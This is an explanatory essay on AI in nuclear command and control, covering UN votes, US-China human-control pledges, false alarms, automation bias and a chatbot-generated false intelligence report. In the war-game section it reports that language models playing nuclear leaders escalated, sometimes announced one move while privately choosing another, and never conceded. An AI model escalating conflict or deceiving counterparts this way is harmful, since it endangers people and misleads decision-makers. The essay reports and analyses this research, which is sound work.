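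The United Nations General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that all nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained. China is not among the opponents, so it abstained. India and Pakistan did not vote against the resolution either.

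Three of the four governments quoted in the preamble voted no, even though it quotes the Lima sentence and the British and French pledge with approval and urges other states to make similar declarations. The most direct explanation on record is for a different vote. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that when the US opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, its delegation warned against "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. The same worry may have driven the nuclear vote. The nuclear resolution also starts from the premise that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee safety, which is hard for a state that relies on them to endorse.

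The Pentagon repeated its own pledge on human control less than three months after the American vote, so it would be wrong to read that vote as a retreat.

Nuclear-armed states and other countries have remained divided since. At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned about AI in command systems. WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

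### Did the Lima promise cost anything?

P. W. Singer, who writes about the future of war, has argued that a promise like this gives up nothing because no leader would hand the decision to AI anyway. Sullivan came close to conceding the point. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports him saying that the statement did not come from concern that either country was about to give AI control of its weapons. He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start. McGuire also supports Singer's argument, at least for the United States, by reasoning that taking the president out of the decision would add a lot of risk and save only a few stressful minutes.

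A leader who fears that a first strike will kill everyone with the authority to retaliate has a reason to automate the response, so "no leader would" is too strong as a general rule. The Soviet Union acted on that fear, and China could come to share it. Sullivan's remark suggests that Washington saw no sign of this in 2024, but the promise would matter most if the temptation to automate arose later.

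Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have both worked on AI at the Center for a New American Security, see value in a first shared norm. The best argument for one is probably that it's easier to get a promise to keep people in charge before doing so starts to look like a handicap. It will start to look like one if Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, is right. He said he would already take a driverless Waymo over an average human driver, and expected AI to do much of the intelligence and targeting work better than a sleep-deprived 25-year-old within 5 or 10 years. Vaddi replied that using a nuclear weapon is a political decision, which depends on things like how the other country's people will react, so better analysis doesn't remove the need for a president's judgment.

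The Lima statement doesn't require either government to reveal anything, and a norm that nobody can check does little to reassure a suspicious rival. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a program chose to fire, let alone whether the person was just approving the program's recommendation.

Singer seems right that the US gave up very little by making the promise, since it had already made a broader one. For China, discussing nuclear policy with Washington at all may have been a concession, which would explain why such a modest sentence took so long. The promise could still be useful as a basis for a more specific one.

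### Trump and Xi in 2026

After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The two governments also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), carried by ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the Chinese version uses the word "AI" and puts the next exchange in November rather than by November.

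Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons or defines an incident. The channel could still help in a nuclear crisis. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's warning network, for example, officials could call to explain that nobody had ordered it. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That work is more obviously connected to nuclear risk.

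The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, also quotes him as saying AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should start without a human involved.

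If Bessent described the talks accurately, the new understanding is broader than the Lima sentence because it includes conventional weapons. It would presumably cover an AI-directed attack on the other side's missile launchers. But it is also weaker, because an officer who glances at a recommendation and clicks "approve" is "involved" in the decision without really controlling it. Bessent's phrases also differ in scope. "Any military decisions" could include a judgment that a radar track is a missile, whereas "major military actions" probably would not.

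Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Xi had made a similar point in Washington in September, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The Chinese phrase is about AI in general, so it doesn't confirm Bessent's more specific claim about military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

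For now, the Lima sentence is better documented than the Shenzhen understanding, because both governments published it in the same words. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put that understanding in writing.

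## What experts argue about automation and escalation

Hardly anyone in this debate proposes letting a machine order a nuclear strike. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a misleading caricature. It describes a more plausible danger, in which a president makes the decision but has only information from software to go on.

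### Deferring to the machine

Experts in this debate often cite two Cold War false alarms. In one, on November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers checked with crews at the radar and satellite sites, who saw no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the attack wasn't real.

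On September 26, 1983, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when Soviet satellites indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a malfunction. By his later account, he doubted the warning because a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He also said he wasn't sure. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust.

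According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have treated the 1979 alarm as real, because a realistic training tape contains the readings a real attack would produce. I think that depends on where the AI got its data. A program that read the same data as NORAD's screens would have been fooled, but one with its own feed from the radars could have detected the mismatch as fast as the officers did.

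Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm, that nobody starts a war with five missiles, came from outside the sensor data. Matthew Bunn made much the same point about the single missile in Bigelow's film. An engineer could write that rule into software, but an enemy who learned of it could exploit it by opening with five missiles aimed at the command system.

Neither case involved machine learning, and in both, people doubted the computer. They show that officers can overrule a warning, but not how often they would. Recent studies of chatbots offer more direct evidence on automation bias. Defense One (2026) reported that Wharton researchers found people scrutinizing language models' answers less and less, and relying on them even when they knew the answers were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Warning crews have much more practice than ordinary chatbot users at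 judging alarms, so the effect may be weaker among them.

Better software could make officers more likely to trust a mistaken warning. Petrov distrusted his satellites partly because they were new. An officer whose software has classified a thousand routine launches correctly has good reason to trust it on the next one, even though that launch might be nothing like the others. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. P. W. Singer writes in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that there are no training data for fighting a nuclear war.

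Singer takes this as a reason governments won't hand nuclear decisions to AI. It is less reassuring about warning software, which has plenty of peacetime data and so can build an impressive record before anyone tests it in a crisis.

### Time to think

Even a president who distrusts software could have trouble with the amount of information it produces. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an October article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin (2026) start from a human weakness that psychologists call psychic numbing. Our feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims, so a million deaths can register as just a number.

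Their main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran, in which a nuclear strike on a major city would end the fighting sooner and spare American troops. Support for the strike was only four percentage points lower among participants told it would kill 2 million civilians (27.6%) than among those told it would kill 100,000 (31.6%).

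Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. About 35% now chose the smaller strike, which apparently looked better next to the larger one.

Slovic and Lin conclude that accurate information isn't enough to produce good judgment. They then add AI, which can deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can digest them. In their hypothetical exercise, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation. The software has made no mistake. (The other side might only be hiding its launchers.)

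The survey supports the first half of this argument better than the second. It involved no AI and no time pressure like that of a crisis, and its participants were members of the public rather than presidents. The claim that AI would worsen the numbing is plausible, but this experiment did not test it. The finding about paired options seems more directly useful, because decision-support software would produce lists of options like these.

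Singer worries that boost-glide weapons, which use AI to maneuver around radars and defenses, could cut the time leaders have to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. Leaders under such pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, some of the most dangerous American options came up in the first days, but leaders had time to reject them.

The single-digit figure needs qualifying, because a boost-glide weapon still takes off on a rocket, and infrared satellites can detect the launch. The defender mainly loses early confirmation from radar and a good idea of the target. That loss is still serious for a system that relies on two kinds of sensor agreeing.

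The opposing view is that AI could give leaders more time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* acknowledges that AI could resolve conflicting signals faster, and Hays and some of the federation's workshop participants hoped it would allow longer deliberation. In Blair's high-pressure case, warning crews take three minutes to assess an attack and the president has six to decide. If software made the assessment instantly, the president would have nine minutes. But gaining all three extra minutes would mean removing the crews' check, and a human check caught the 1979 error.

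A more modest tool could help the crews without replacing them and might save a minute. The gains would be larger in a crisis that builds over days, when officials have time to look into what the software finds. Even then, an adversary with similar software might also act faster.

### Models that escalate in war games

If presidents are going to get options from language models, it matters what kind of options the models tend to choose. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

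On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number for scoring, but the models saw only written descriptions.

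The study became famous for finding that in 95% of games (20 of 21), at least one side reached 450 or higher on the scale. Payne describes these as games with tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear use short of an all-out exchange. However, some actions above 450 are threats, including "Strategic Nuclear Threat" at 850 and "Final Nuclear Warning" at 950. A game in which one side went straight to such a threat would count toward the 95% even if nobody had fired a nuclear weapon.

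The figure is also not a share of decisions. Singer writes that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which is wrong. The models made about 650 moves, and fewer than half were nuclear even if we count alerts and threats. Nor does 95% refer to all-out nuclear war, which was rare:

| Model | Share of its games reaching 450 | Reaching 850 | Reaching all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
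| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, through simulated accidents |

By design, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 chose 725 in one game and 950 in another, and the simulation turned both into all-out war. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only escalate, and could only happen after a game had reached the nuclear part of the scale. Real failures can also make an action less aggressive, as when a missile fails to launch. This criticism mostly affects the results at the top of the scale, but an accident could also have pushed some games past 450.

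It doesn't explain away all the results. The models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when they were losing. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached 450 in every game and won 75% against the others. Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the story. Still, a model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure might not stay restrained when a missile is in flight.

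The games also rewarded aggression. Every game had a winner, territory counted toward winning, and some prompts included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. The only game that stayed below 450 was GPT-5.2 against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went past nuclear signaling.

Payne did not compare the models with human players, but he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did. It simulated a US-China crisis and found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts. In another 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran war games with five older models. All five escalated at times, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now mainly of historical interest, and Payne's three are no longer the newest either. The repeated finding of escalation is more informative than any one percentage.

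This evidence is about models acting as leaders. An adviser has a different job, and a president can ignore bad advice. To learn how a model's advice affects decisions, researchers would need to compare the decisions officials make with and without its help. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and he presents the games partly as a way to study strategy.

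Singer's objection goes further. He thinks leaders are too confident in their own judgment to follow a machine against it, and that voters would punish anyone who tried. He also sees little military need. Armies want AI to find small moving targets, whereas nuclear plans mostly concern large targets that planners chose long ago. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. (Published requests are weak evidence about a secret program, though.)

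He seems right about delegation. But a model could influence even a president who doesn't intend to follow its advice. In Slovic and Lin's survey, adding a worse strike to the list of options made the smaller strike more popular. A model that tends to list harsh options might have a similar effect, and the president could still feel fully in charge.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

The clearest recent example of AI misleading people in charge did not involve nuclear launch. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story of September 18, describes a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran.

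*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's account that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst also had AI write up the result in the usual report format, so it looked routine to readers elsewhere in the military.

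Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Unlike the first claim, which is factual, the second is the source's guess about what China would have done. According to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying.

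The case involved no nuclear weapon, warning sensor or launch procedure. It is still relevant because the error arose under direct human supervision, as *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) emphasizes. A person asked the question, a person sent the report, and other people prepared to act on it, so a rule requiring a human in the loop would have made no difference.

As in the 1979 alarm, when a training tape looked like a real attack, the report looked like ordinary intelligence, and people caught the mistake by going back to the original evidence. The officials dealing with the ship could do that before anyone boarded it, but a president with six minutes would have to rely on someone else having checked.

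We can't tell from one case whether AI makes intelligence worse overall. Analysts made serious mistakes long before chatbots, including about Iraq's weapons, and nobody outside the military knows how many AI-assisted reports were right. But CNN also found that military and intelligence organizations use different systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI output, which makes a similar mistake more likely.

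A mistake like this could also lead to nuclear escalation even if it happened outside nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also support nuclear forces, the country that loses them could think a nuclear strike is coming.

### Proposed remedies

A fail-safe review is a systematic search for ways a nuclear system could produce a false warning, let in a hacker or allow an unauthorized launch. Congress ordered one for American nuclear forces in the defense act for fiscal 2022, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative has urged other nuclear-armed states to conduct their own. Reviewers could test AI the same way by feeding realistic fake attacks into new warning software and checking whether officers could still recognize the warnings as false.

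*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that nobody could verify a treaty limiting AI in nuclear systems, because even an inspector on site can't be sure what code a computer normally runs. It favors self-imposed limits, which a country can adopt alone, with AI confined mainly to low-stakes jobs where people have time to review the output and clear standards for judging it. Chatham House puts more hope in diplomacy, which a country could pursue alongside its own limits. It suggests extending the Biden–Xi understanding to all nuclear-armed states or having each make its own declaration.

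More time to decide would help with almost every problem above, whether or not AI caused it. The most direct way to gain that time is to stop planning to launch missiles on warning. Blair's proposal to scrap the silo missiles would remove the main reason to hurry. Supporters of those missiles reply that the silos force an attacker to use hundreds of warheads on them. Blair's plan also relies on submarines staying hidden, and better sensors combined with AI might eventually find them, which would bring back the pressure to fire early.

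Another proposal is a two-person rule for the president, like the one for launch crews. A second official, such as the defense secretary, would have to agree to a launch, perhaps only if the US were using nuclear weapons first. This would protect against a reckless or confused president. It would protect much less against a false warning if both people were looking at the same AI-generated summary, since an error in it could mislead them both. The second official would be more useful with a separate source of information, such as a direct line to the radar crews.
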